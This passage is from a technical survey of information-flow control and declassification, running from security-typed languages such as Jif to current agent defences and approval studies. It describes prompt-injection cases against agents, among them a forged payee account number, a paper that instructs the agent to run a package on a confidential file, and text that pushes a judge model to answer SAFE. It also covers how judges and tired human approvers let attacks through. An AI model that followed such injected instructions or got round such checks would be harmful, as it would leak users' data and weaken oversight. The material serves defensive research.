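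Using a release leaves every label unchanged, so the next message containing the same secret needs a new release. Lowering a label requires a separate administrative permission for that item, which the model cannot request through its memory tools. Even where the recipient is cleared, no release can lower the integrity requirement. A user could therefore approve sending one bank statement to the print shop as proof of payment, but could not use a release to make the shop's account number trusted. APPA's rulings can relax either kind of requirement, which makes them more useful for the invoice and more dangerous if someone approves the wrong one. Both systems still depend on the attention of whoever approves the call.

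### What programmers learned from Jif

The main objection to developer-written rules is the work and expertise they demand. Programmers have tried to write them since long before agents existed, using security-typed languages, the best known of which is Jif, an extension of Java. In these languages, a variable's type includes a label, and the compiler rejects a program that could leak labelled data unless the programmer explicitly marks the release.

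Early Jif programs were small. *Security-Typed Languages for Implementation of Cryptographic Protocols* (Askarov and Sabelfeld, 2005) describes what was then the largest, a poker game in which two players deal cards without trusting each other or a dealer. *Understanding Practical Application Development in Security-typed Languages* (Hicks, Ahmadizadeh and McDaniel) presents an email program, JPmail, as the first real-world application. *From Trusted to Secure* (Hicks, Rueda and colleagues, 2007) adapts JPmail to a security-focused version of Linux and rewrites the core of logrotate, which archives old log files. *SIF* (Chong, Vikram and Myers) builds a message system that holds mail for approval, a shared calendar, and a library of user functions for both. *Cocoon* (2023) brings similar labels to Rust and tests them on Spotify TUI, a terminal music player.

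The published counts of release points are:

| Program | Lines of code | Release points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker game | About 4,500 | 14 in the main class | Askarov and Sabelfeld |
| Message system | 1,325 | 76 annotations for 14 releases | Chong and colleagues |
| Calendar | 1,779 | 73 annotations for 17 releases | Chong and colleagues |
| User library | 925 | 31 annotations for 8 releases | Chong and colleagues |
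| logrotate | Not given | None | Hicks and colleagues |
| Spotify TUI | Over 12,000 | 17 calls | *Cocoon* |

The rows count slightly different things. Chong and colleagues include endorsements, while the poker game concerns only secrets. Chong and colleagues also group annotations that serve one purpose, because releasing a record in Jif can mean releasing each of its fields separately. Still, one person could read all the releases in most of these programs in an afternoon.

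Of the 39 releases in Chong and colleagues' code, 26 were needed because the programmers had given shared data, such as the full set of calendar events, a strict label that forced every use through an explicit check. Another 12 were required by the application's purpose, such as showing an event to a newly invited guest. Only one was needed because the compiler could not verify that the code was safe. logrotate needed no releases because its data flows only from public configuration files to logs that are more secret.

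The labels took far more work than the releases. About a quarter of the lines in Chong and colleagues' code carry label annotations, and they sometimes had to change a function's declared labels several times as they found unforeseen flows. The poker game took a graduate student about 60 hours to write in Java, another 150 to convert to Jif and another 80 to split into separate programs for the two players, not counting the time spent learning Jif. Hicks and colleagues write that programming in Jif may be "a frustrating endeavor", partly because the compiler requires programmers to handle every possible error in case it reveals a secret.

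Converting the poker game exposed possible leaks in the Java version, including error messages that depended on secret values. It also meant that a reviewer checking secrecy by hand had to examine only the 14 release points, as long as the labels and library descriptions were right.

Jif programs can call ordinary Java libraries, but someone has to declare the libraries' labels by hand in a file that the compiler trusts. Askarov and Sabelfeld found that the file supplied with Jif misdescribed a standard function for copying arrays, so the compiler accepted a program that used the function to copy a secret array into a public one. A tool contract for an agent carries the same risk because the engine relies on it in the same way.

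Such descriptions can also hide releases from a reviewer. Two of the poker game's release points extract values that are public by nature, such as the public half of an encryption key. Askarov and Sabelfeld point out that a programmer could avoid an explicit release of the key by declaring in the library's description that the function returns public data. The information would still flow, but Jif would no longer detect it. A program may therefore have few release points only because the programmer has moved some releases into the labels.

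Another limitation of Jif is that its release statement controls who may authorise a release but not when it happens. At the end of the poker game, the players reveal their secret keys so that each can check for cheating, but revealing a key earlier would expose the cards. The programmers had to build their own "seal", a flag that the program checks as it runs. APPA's log conditions handle cases like this directly, so a developer today would have less to build.

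### The same work for agents

To secure an agent, a developer labels tools and their fields instead of variables, which should be less work per program but is still considerable. The policies for CXI's evaluation covered 24 sinks, for which Santos-Grueiro counted 149 fields to classify, 85 of them protected, and 141 tests for the validators. At that rate, a company with 200 consequential tools would have more than 1,200 fields to classify.

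Expertise did not prevent mistakes either. The first audit of these policies produced 18 findings, half of them serious. They included releases with no stated destination, approvals that relied on ordinary text, and payloads that the policy treated as plain data even though they could change a system's behaviour. The final audit found nothing left that blocked the policies' use, but Santos-Grueiro warns that policies written by others would need their own review.

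### Annotating a little at a time

The usual reply is that developers don't have to label everything at once. *Cocoon* protected a single secret in Spotify TUI, the credential the player uses to identify itself to Spotify. This added 167 lines and removed 54 in a codebase of more than 12,000. Of the 17 release calls, 14 were needed to pass the secret to something outside the program, and the other three released values that reveal nothing useful, such as whether the credential had the wrong format.

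Partial labelling creates risks where labelled and unlabelled code meet. Cocoon programs must strip the label from a secret before passing it to an ordinary library function, then put the label back on the result. *Filament* (2026), a later Rust library, points out that if the programmer forgets to restore the label, the compiler reports no error and the secret can leak. Filament attaches the label to the result automatically. It also needs special blocks only around decisions that depend on secrets, and it used 3 of them where Cocoon used 36. This suggests that some of the work of writing exceptions in older systems came from awkward tools rather than the task itself.

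APPA applies the same idea to agents. When a tool has no contract, its results get an "unknown" label, which is neither trusted nor untrusted. The agent can keep working with them until it reaches a sink that requires a known label. The engine then looks for a cast and blocks the call if the developer registered none. Developers can therefore annotate only the tools whose results cause blocks. This is safer than the default in Microsoft's framework, where unlabelled results count as public.

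The safety of this shortcut depends on the ceilings. Let λ be the label that a cast assigns, m its ceiling, and t the label that a careful developer would have given the data. The engine enforces

m ⊑ λ

so the cast can never assign a label less restrictive than its ceiling. For partial annotation to be as safe as full annotation, λ must also be at least as restrictive as the correct label:

t ⊑ λ

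The engine cannot check this because nobody has written t down. If the developer sets the ceiling cautiously enough that t ⊑ m, the second condition follows from the first and a mistaken classifier cannot do any harm. With a looser ceiling, the guarantee depends on the classifier being right.

Developers probably cannot postpone annotating sinks in the same way. An unknown label blocks a payment only if the payment tool's contract requires a trusted account number, so developers have to find and annotate the consequential tools before relying on the agent. Annotating gradually also tempts them to register a permissive cast whenever a block annoys users. *APPA* leaves for future work the question of how easily people can write its policies, and its experiments used only policies written by its own designers.

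## The case for deciding each release when it arises

A developer who writes a rule in March cannot know which invoice will arrive in June or why the user will want it paid. Some researchers therefore have the user or a separate model decide on each exception while the agent is working. When the agent tries to send the print shop a bank statement, for example, the system stops and asks whether to allow that one message. *APPA*'s authority rulings work this way, within limits that a developer sets in advance.

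Labels still matter in this approach because they show which actions need no decision. The approach works only if labels keep release requests rare and whoever decides those requests decides well. The evidence that labels keep requests rare is much stronger than the evidence that the requests are decided well.

### Asking only when the labels fail

In early 2025, OpenAI's GPTs, which are custom versions of ChatGPT, asked users to confirm every tool call. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, proposed asking only when labels cannot show that a call is safe. Their system works as follows:

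1. A screener picks out the parts of the conversation that the next step depends on and joins their labels.
2. The system hides every part whose label may not flow to that joined label.
3. The main model proposes a tool call based on what is left.
4. If the policy permits the call at that label, the system runs it. Otherwise, it asks the user.

With a good screener, the rent payment would go through without a question, but the user would have to confirm the invoice payment.

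The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each passage influences the output. Both make mistakes, but as in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, the main model never receives the text that was left out, so a mistake can only spoil the task or cause an unnecessary request. This does not protect against wrong or missing labels. Developers have to supply the labels, and the system treats unlabelled text as trusted and public.

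Zhong and colleagues built 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking to count confirmation requests. Confirming every call led to unnecessary requests in 11 tasks, compared with 3 for the language-model screener and 6 for the attention screener. Each screener also missed a necessary request in 4 tasks. By design, the main model doesn't see the private data when a request is missed, so a miss can spoil the task but doesn't cause a leak.

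Zhong and colleagues also ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but nobody answered the confirmation requests, so the system skipped the calls that needed confirmation. It stopped every attack that broke the policy. Without attacks, it completed about 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent when it used one screener and 7% fewer when it used the other. Most of the loss came from chat tasks in which the agent had to act on web pages, which the researchers consider unsafe without confirmation.

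### A planner that knows the policies

Prudentia, the agent that can ask a user to endorse an email, goes further by telling the planner which calls will cause a request. Kolluri and colleagues built it on FIDES, so untrusted data starts out hidden in variables. The tool descriptions state each tool's policy, and the model keeps track of its conversation's label. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make next. It then has two options:

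- Ask the user to endorse the data. The conversation stays trusted, and later calls that require a trusted context need no approval.
- Open the data without endorsement. The conversation becomes untrusted, and the user may have to approve later calls one by one.

The second option, opening data without endorsement, is better when no consequential calls will follow. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. Prudentia only had to report what the calendar entries and the email said, so it opened them without endorsement and finished without asking the user anything. The model chooses between the two options, but a program decides whether a call needs approval, so injected text cannot turn off the approval request.

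Kolluri and colleagues measure autonomy in two ways. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that break the policy and therefore need a human. Then

human load = Σ v(τ), summed over the runs that complete their task

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v(τ) ≤ k) / (all tasks)

The task completion rate (TCR) at k = 0, written TCR@0, is the share of tasks the agent completes with no human help. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies were unfair to information-flow control because they compared protected agents at k = 0 with unprotected agents that had no such limit. The table gives their AgentDojo results for the oldest and newest models they tested.

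| Agent | Human load, GPT-4o | TCR@0, GPT-4o | Human load, GPT-5 | TCR@0, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 59.4 | 28.0% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic with labels | 39.4 | 38.4% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many human decisions as FIDES and completed slightly more tasks overall. With GPT-4o, it did worse on both measures, so the design seems to depend on a model that can plan around the policies.

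The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that operate a web browser in simulated copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and the forum Reddit. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, and it needed between one and four approvals per task on average. No attack diverted Prudentia, which required no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, the WASP user only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires reading what strangers have written. The result shows that labels can remove unnecessary approval requests, but the benchmark contains no difficult releases.

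### Showing effects instead of commands

Shell commands are harder to judge in advance, because a short command can start a script that does almost anything. Flowsh, a command-line shell designed by Kim and colleagues, runs the command and then asks about its effects.

The command runs in a sandbox, where Flowsh records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, and joins their labels. Changes to files go into a temporary layer above the real ones. When the command ends, Flowsh checks whether data with the joined label may flow into each changed file. If all the flows are allowed, it applies the changes. Otherwise, it lists the blocked files and asks the user to accept or discard all the changes together, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent.

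Flowsh cannot take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. It checks even requests to read a page, because the address can contain a secret. If the policy forbids the request, Flowsh holds it back and gives the agent an approval number. The agent can submit that number with a new command, and Flowsh asks the user before running it. An approval covers one label and one destination, for that command only.

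In one example, a user asks an agent to compare a confidential project with published research. A downloaded paper contains an injected instruction to install a package and run it on the project's design document. An ordinary approval prompt would show the user only the commands, while Flowsh can show that untrusted data would overwrite protected files and confidential data would go to an outside server.

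Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks of their own and on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, running each task three times.

| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Labels on the agent only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
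| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Compared with the lax sandbox, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower. The comparison somewhat overstates Flowsh's advantage in approvals, because the test added an approval request for every call that a system could not guarantee to be safe, and a sandbox that allows everything can guarantee the safety of very few calls. However, some of the lost Terminal-Bench tasks failed only because Flowsh stops background processes when a command ends.

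The few remaining requests in the office tasks all came from tasks that mixed untrusted and secret data. When nobody was available to answer, the agent completed only 6 of 27 runs of these tasks, down from 21. In attack tests, the first request concerned the attack in 39 of 45 runs, so in those runs the user would not have had to click through harmless requests first.

No attack succeeded, but Kim and colleagues used a simulated approver that refused every call the attack had influenced and allowed the rest. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed that a human would stop the attacks.

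### Approval by habit

Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, which reports that people approve roughly 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the same figure without describing the sample. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

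If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The August announcement also describes an experiment that gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding project with an agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also used the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

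Evidence from ordinary use suggests the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects.

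Many users also turn single decisions into permanent ones. Anthropic found that 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Such approvals are therefore a poor basis for a standing rule.

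### Whether fewer and clearer requests help

Defenders of case-by-case decisions can reply that labels reduce the number of requests and that better explanations improve the answers. The experiment with the testers gives only limited support to the first point. People did worse as prompts accumulated, but even early in a session they approved about five in six dangerous commands, so most of the danger would remain if they saw fewer prompts of the same kind. Labels might also help by raising the share of requests that are dangerous, which would give people more reason to read them, but the experiment did not test this.

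In another study, participants who saw fewer prompts also stopped less overreach. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions by a simulated agent, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. The second group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Participants in that group had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

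The groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the reduction in prompts may not have caused the worse result. The participants also chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. People evidently want to judge each case, but these choices do not show whether they judge well.

Giving approvers better explanations has more support. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. An injection makes the agent copy the full invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the approver knows how the agent made the file. In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces.

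| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear whether the final rearrangement helped, because the 95% interval for its effect runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Decisions took twice as long with the best interface as with the simplest one, which users would probably tolerate only if requests were rare.

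The conditions were also favourable, since sessions were short and every other request was unsafe, but even the best group approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If Flowsh's users erred at that rate, roughly one in four attacks that reached them would succeed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has verified whether the information Flowsh can show would improve people's decisions.

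Some decisions also need facts that the user doesn't have. A prompt could show that the account number came from an outsider's email, but few people know their print shop's account number. Comparing it with the supplier register would show whether it is correct, and a developer can write that check in advance. But the user is the best judge of whether to send the shop a bank statement. The case for asking the user therefore seems stronger for releasing secrets than for endorsing facts.

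### A model as the judge

A model can replace the human approver, which avoids the problem of fatigue. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic now uses by default for many customers, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and its block rate did not fall during long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed.

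In an earlier test by Anthropic, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 routine ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The judge also uses criteria written in advance, including more than twenty kinds of action to block and a list of exceptions. So people still have to write rules, which a model then has to interpret.

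Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use labels to narrow the question the judge must answer. They consider an agent that holds someone's private records, which outsiders try to extract through requests that look like ordinary work. Their system, FlowSeal, uses code that the agent cannot influence to intercept every tool call, and it tracks which records the agent has read. The agent may write freely to recipients the records' owner trusts but may not write to those the owner has blocked. For all other recipients, a content checker, which is a separate call to a language model, makes the decision.

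The checker sees the full text of the protected records that may have influenced the message, and the exact message. It doesn't see the conversation, so it never reads the attacker's reasons for wanting the information. It answers SAFE if nothing in the message could derive from the records, and BLOCKED otherwise. It gives no explanation, since that could reveal the secret. For content c and destination d, the rule is

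allow the write if label(c) ⊑ label(d), or if checker(c, d) = SAFE

Shim and colleagues prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly returns SAFE. The checker tests only whether a message contains a secret. The owner must still decide whether it would be right to share that secret, and the agent can ask them for consent.

With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked across all the attacks. In one attack, an outsider asks the agent to tidy a shared page by deleting false entries about a patient, so the remaining entries reveal the truth. This attack leaked 75.6% of the items when a detailed prompt was the only defence, and 2.3% with FlowSeal. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

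Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker with fixed answers, using an attack that presents the leak as joint work on a shared document:

| Checker | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |

The checker clearly accounts for much of the protection. But some items counted as leaked even when it blocked everything, so differences of about a percentage point mean little. The figures describe the whole system, not the checker's own error rate. The checker's main known faults are that it misses secrets the agent has paraphrased and blocks harmless messages that mention a record by name.

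FlowSeal also prevented too much legitimate sharing. In a test where owners would consent if asked, only 32.7% of the authorised items reached the recipient, compared with 61% to 86% under the prompt-based defences. The agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal, so owners never got to decide on many of the disclosures.

### Judges that read untrusted text

If a judge reads text that an attacker wrote, the attacker may influence whether the system releases data. Robust declassification forbids that influence. Shim and colleagues demonstrated the problem on real Gmail and Notion accounts with PrivacyChecker, an earlier defence in which a model reviews the record of the agent's actions. The attacker's page described the task as coordinating medical treatment, and the judge repeated that description and approved the disclosure. With PrivacyChecker, 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked,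 and with FlowSeal none did. PrivacyChecker only gives advice, which the agent can ignore, so its judge may not have caused every leak.

FlowSeal's checker is better protected but still reads text from outsiders. A message may include words the attacker supplied, and a protected record may be an email from a stranger. Either could contain an instruction to answer SAFE. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model, so their leak rates do not show how often such an instruction would work. They also point out that an attacker could split a secret across several messages that each look harmless.

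The judge in auto mode reads less. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes the tool results, where most injections arrive, and the agent's explanations, which might persuade the judge to accept a bad action. A tool call can still contain words copied from an attacker's email. In an outside test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on. Only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the test is stronger evidence that the models resist injections than that the judge stops them.

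Removing the tool results also prevents the judge from determining where a value came from. In the invoice example, its input would contain a request to pay the print shop and a proposed payment to some account, but nothing connecting the two. Labels record this origin, and a program could pass them to the judge without passing on the attacker's text. Kim and colleagues suggest giving model approvers this information, but whether it would improve their decisions is still unknown.

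## Automatic placement and inference of declassifiers in ordinary programs

Developers find declassification rules laborious to write, and users who decide case by case often approve the wrong thing. Long before agents existed, researchers tried to pass some of this work to program analysis, meaning tools that examine a program's code automatically. The work consists of three tasks:

- **Placing** a release means finding where in the code an existing rule has to run.
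- **Inferring** a release means working out what the code already lets through.
- **Authorising** a release means deciding that it is acceptable.

Program analysis can place rules reliably and infer releases with some errors. Authorising has stayed with people.

Much of this research concerns web applications and sanitizers, which are functions that make untrusted data safe for a particular use. For example, a sanitizer can disable code hidden in a customer's comment before a web page displays it. Treating a sanitizer's output as safe is a form of endorsement.

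### Placing a rule that someone has written

In *Towards Fully Automatic Placement of Security Sanitizers and Declassifiers*, Livshits and Chong (2013) argue that developers should leave sanitizers out of their code and let a tool insert them. Someone first writes a table with a row for each type of source and a column for each type of sink. Each cell lists the sanitizer required for data going from that source to that sink, if any. In one example, a phone app may send a user's data to its own host unchanged but must remove sensitive information before sending anything to an advertiser.

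The tool then examines a graph of the program, in which nodes compute or store data and edges show where data moves. Let P(s, t) be the table's entry for source s and sink t. A placement is valid if, for every s and t,

every value that flows from s to t passes through P(s, t) exactly once and through no other sanitizer

If the entry is empty, the value must not pass through any sanitizer. The tool cannot sanitize everything, because repeating a sanitizer can corrupt the data. Livshits and Chong cite a study in which 5 of 24 sanitizers gave a different result when applied twice.

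Consider an ordinary accounting program with six nodes. Account numbers arrive from imported emails or from an employee's keyboard. Both go into one record, and a router sends the number either to a payment function or to a web page. Suppose the company writes this table:

| | To payment | To web page |
|---|---|---|
| From email | Match against the supplier register | Disable code |
| From keyboard | Nothing | Disable code |

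The simplest method is entirely static, meaning the tool places all sanitizers before the program runs. It puts a sanitizer at a node only if every path through that node needs the same one, and it picks the last such node on the path. Here only the web page qualifies. The payment function doesn't, because some of the numbers it receives need the register match and others need no sanitizer. Numbers from emails would therefore reach it unchecked.

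When static placement fails, Livshits and Chong work with edges and let the running program carry some of the information:

| Edge | Is the source clear? | Is the sink clear? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to record | Yes | No | Tags the number "email" |
| Keyboard to record | Yes | No | Tags the number "keyboard" |
| Record to router | No | No | Carries the tag along |
| Router to payment | No | Yes | Reads the tag and matches only numbers from email |
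| Router to web page | No | Yes | Disables code, whatever the tag |

No single edge identifies both the source and the sink, so the tag has to carry the source forward until the sink is known. The tool sanitizes at the earliest edge where it no longer matters which of the remaining sinks the data reaches. Livshits and Chong prove that this always produces a valid placement for the supplied graph and table.

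The proof does not cover the table's contents. If the company had written "check the format" in the cell for emails and payments, the tool would have put the format check on the same edge. The placement would be just as valid, and an attacker's well-formed account number would go through.

Other placement tools divide the work in a similar way. Livshits and Chong discuss an earlier method by King and colleagues, which looked for the smallest set of points that cuts every path from a secret input to a public output. In the accounting program, one point between the record and the router would cut every path, but it would apply the same treatment to the payment and the web page, which need different ones. The smallest set of release points is also not necessarily the least harmful. In Lifty, a language that Yang, Itzhaky and Solar-Lezama helped to design, the programmer attaches a policy to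 sensitive data at its source, and the system inserts the necessary access checks throughout the code.

### How well placement worked

Livshits and Chong tested both methods on nine business web applications, the largest with 1.8 million lines of code. They ignored the sanitizers already in the code and used a single table with four sanitizers. Static placement alone correctly treated between 50% and 93% of the paths in the seven applications whose paths they could count.

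The method with tags treats every path correctly but needs extra code on some edges. On average, it needed this code on 6.19 times fewer edges than a simple system that tracks all data between sources and sinks. A few small programs raise that average. The median reduction was about threefold, and the largest application had only a 1.44-fold reduction, with extra code on two thirds of all edges. In artificial graphs, the reduction similarly fell from about 27-fold to 1.5-fold as the graphs became denser. Livshits and Chong did not measure how much the extra code slows a program down.

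Their method follows only explicit flows. It also doesn't work well when a program joins text from two kinds of source, because the table has no row for the mixture. They suggest sanitizing each part before joining them, or tagging individual characters.

### Describing what a program already releases

Vaughan and Chong (2011), in *Inference of expressive declassification policies*, start from a finished program and ask what an observer could learn from its output. In their example, a program reads a credit card number and prints the last four digits if the customer wants a receipt. The programmer marks the two inputs and the output, and the tool infers this policy:

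if requestReceipt[0] then Reveal(cc[0] mod 10000)

Here [0] means the most recent input, and "mod 10000" keeps the last four digits. An observer may therefore learn whether the customer asked for a receipt and, if so, those four digits.

The tool gets this result by following the program step by step and keeping an upper limit on what each variable could reveal. The variable holding the printed message starts with the fixed text "No receipt", which reveals nothing. Inside the branch for receipts, it takes on the four digits, and the tool records the condition for entering that branch. Where the branches rejoin, the tool merges the two cases into one conditional policy. Recording the conditions lets the tool cover implicit flows as well as explicit ones.

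A policy can also require a particular function, such as a sanitizer, to run before a release. Of the four dimensions of release that Sabelfeld and Sands describe, this language can therefore specify what is released, when and, to some extent, where, but not who controls the release.

Vaughan and Chong tried the tool on six Java programs of 79 to 1,369 lines, which needed between 2 and 18 annotations each. Two of the programs also existed in Jif, whose hand-written labels and release points are far more numerous:

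| Program | Annotations for the tool | Annotations in Jif | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship game | 6 | About 195 | 9 s |
| Poker game | 6 | About 1,175 | 470 s |

The comparison is biased towards inference, because Jif enforces the programmer's labels, whereas this tool only reports the flows it finds. Still, one report showed that the computer player in a card game did not look at its opponent's hand, and another showed that a password manager revealed passwords only after decrypting them successfully. Vaughan and Chong give no error rate, and they argue that the analysis is sound but do not fully prove it.

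Some of the short policies depend on the programmer relabelling a value by hand. When the computer player draws a card, the card reveals something about the rest of the deck. If the programmer relabels the card as a new input, later policies mention the card but not the deck. Vaughan and Chong call relabelling "useful, but dangerous" because, like any other bad declassification, it can hide a leak. They recommend also reporting what flows into the new label.

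Inference tools leave it to the programmer or a security audit to decide whether an inferred flow is acceptable. If a flow looks wrong, either the program leaks or the analysis was too imprecise, and someone has to find out which. A similar tool for integrity could report that any well-formed account number in an email can reach the payment function, and a reviewer would probably spot that problem sooner in the report than in the code.

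### Learning the rules from common practice

In *Merlin*, Livshits, Nori and colleagues (2009) tried to infer the rules themselves. Security scanners need a list of which functions are sources, sinks and sanitizers. The list that came with the scanner they used, Microsoft's CAT.NET, had 111 functions, only 7 of them sanitizers, and missed many others.

Merlin fills the gaps by assuming that most paths from a source to a sink in existing code are safe. If data often travels from a likely source through some function to a likely sink, that function is probably a sanitizer. Merlin also assumes that programmers rarely sanitize the same data twice, and it favours functions with a high score

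s(m) = (source-to-sink paths through m) / (all paths through m)

These assumptions can contradict each other. On a path with two functions between source and sink, the first assumption makes each function look like a sanitizer, while the second allows only one. Merlin therefore treats the assumptions as probabilities and calculates how likely each function is to have each role. It analyzes groups of three functions at a time instead of every complete path to keep the calculation manageable.

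Livshits and colleagues ran Merlin on ten business web applications and checked its suggestions by hand:

| Suggested role | Suggestions | Confirmed | Unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 114 | 67 | 40 | 7 (6%) |
| Sink | 186 | 75 | 62 | 49 (26%) |
| Sanitizer | 81 | 25 | 25 | 31 (38%) |

Merlin was least accurate about sanitizers, where mistakes are most dangerous. Wrongly listing a function as a sanitizer suppresses real warnings, whereas wrongly listing one as a source or sink mainly causes false alarms. One function that Merlin wrongly suggested as a sanitizer was a standard one that looks up an item in a collection and returns it unchanged.

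With the confirmed suggestions added to its list, the scanner found 322 more real vulnerabilities, 277 of them in one application, and dropped 13 false alarms. People had already removed Merlin's bad suggestions, so these results do not show what would happen if a scanner adopted the suggestions automatically.

Merlin's main assumption also makes common practice the standard for what counts as a sanitizer. If every program in a company checked only the format of an account number before making a payment, the statistics would give good grounds for classifying the format check as a sanitizer.

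### Checking a guess against the code

Scanners still depend on hand-written descriptions of library functions, according to *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026). If a function has no description, the scanner assumes that untrusted data does not pass through it, so a missing description can hide an attack. Newer tools use a language model to fill such gaps. In *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025), a model proposes a project's sources and sinks, and a symbolic analysis then validates them.

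*Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds, 2026) describes a checker that can prove many of the model's predictions correct. In the paper's example, a function writes a web request to a log and returns an error if the request is malformed. The model predicts that data flows from the request to the log and nowhere else. The checker lists the other possible flows, such as from the log back into the request, and tries to prove that none of them can happen. If it cannot prove this directly, it works out what the functions called inside would have to guarantee and checks those guarantees in turn.

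Kishor and colleagues tested 97 guessed descriptions in six large codebases and proved them sound for 93% of the functions covered. With the descriptions, a scanner could prove nine security properties that it had previously timed out on. The proofs cover only explicit flows and assume, among other things, that the code has no unsafe memory operations.

An unreliable model is acceptable here because its guess can be checked against the code, but the code cannot show whether the request ought to reach the log. Two companies could run the same accounting program with the same register check. One has a clerk phone each supplier before changing the register, and the other copies new account numbers from emails. The check is a reasonable endorsement at the first company, but at the second a thief could get past it by emailing a false account number. An analysis of the code alone must give both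 companies the same answer, so the judgement has to draw on something outside the code.

### When the next step is a model's tool call

These methods need a program whose possible paths are fixed before it runs. An agent that chooses one tool call at a time has no such program. Any source it reads could influence any tool it calls later, so in its graph every source leads into the language model and the model leads to every sink. Livshits and Chong's method saved the least on dense graphs like this.

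Their run-time fallback also fails for language models, because it needs tags that travel with the data. A Java program can copy an account number's tag along with the number, but a language model's output carries no tags, so label creep returns.

A fixed table also suits an agent less well than it suits the accounting program, which handles every payment in the same way. Whether an agent should trust an account number may depend on which supplier the user named in the request. Vaughan and Chong's tool could infer little about such an agent except that its output may reveal anything the model has read. Merlin would have to learn from logs of past runs, and attackers may have influenced which paths appear in them.

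### When the agent writes a plan first

Some of these assumptions hold again if the agent writes its whole plan as code before running any tool. *SPA* uses a small language designed for such checks. A plan can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch or loop. It cannot do arithmetic or build text from templates, so every dependency is visible in the plan. The checker carries labels through all the steps, including both sides of each branch, so it can account for a branch that a particular run doesn't take, which CaMeL's run-time tracking missed. Garby and colleagues leave analysing generated plans in advance this way to future work.

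In the invoice example, the checker would find that the untrusted account number flows from the quarantined model to the payment tool, and it would reject the plan before anything ran. It would also identify exactly where an endorsement is needed. A placement tool could insert the register match there if someone had already decided that a register match is sufficient.

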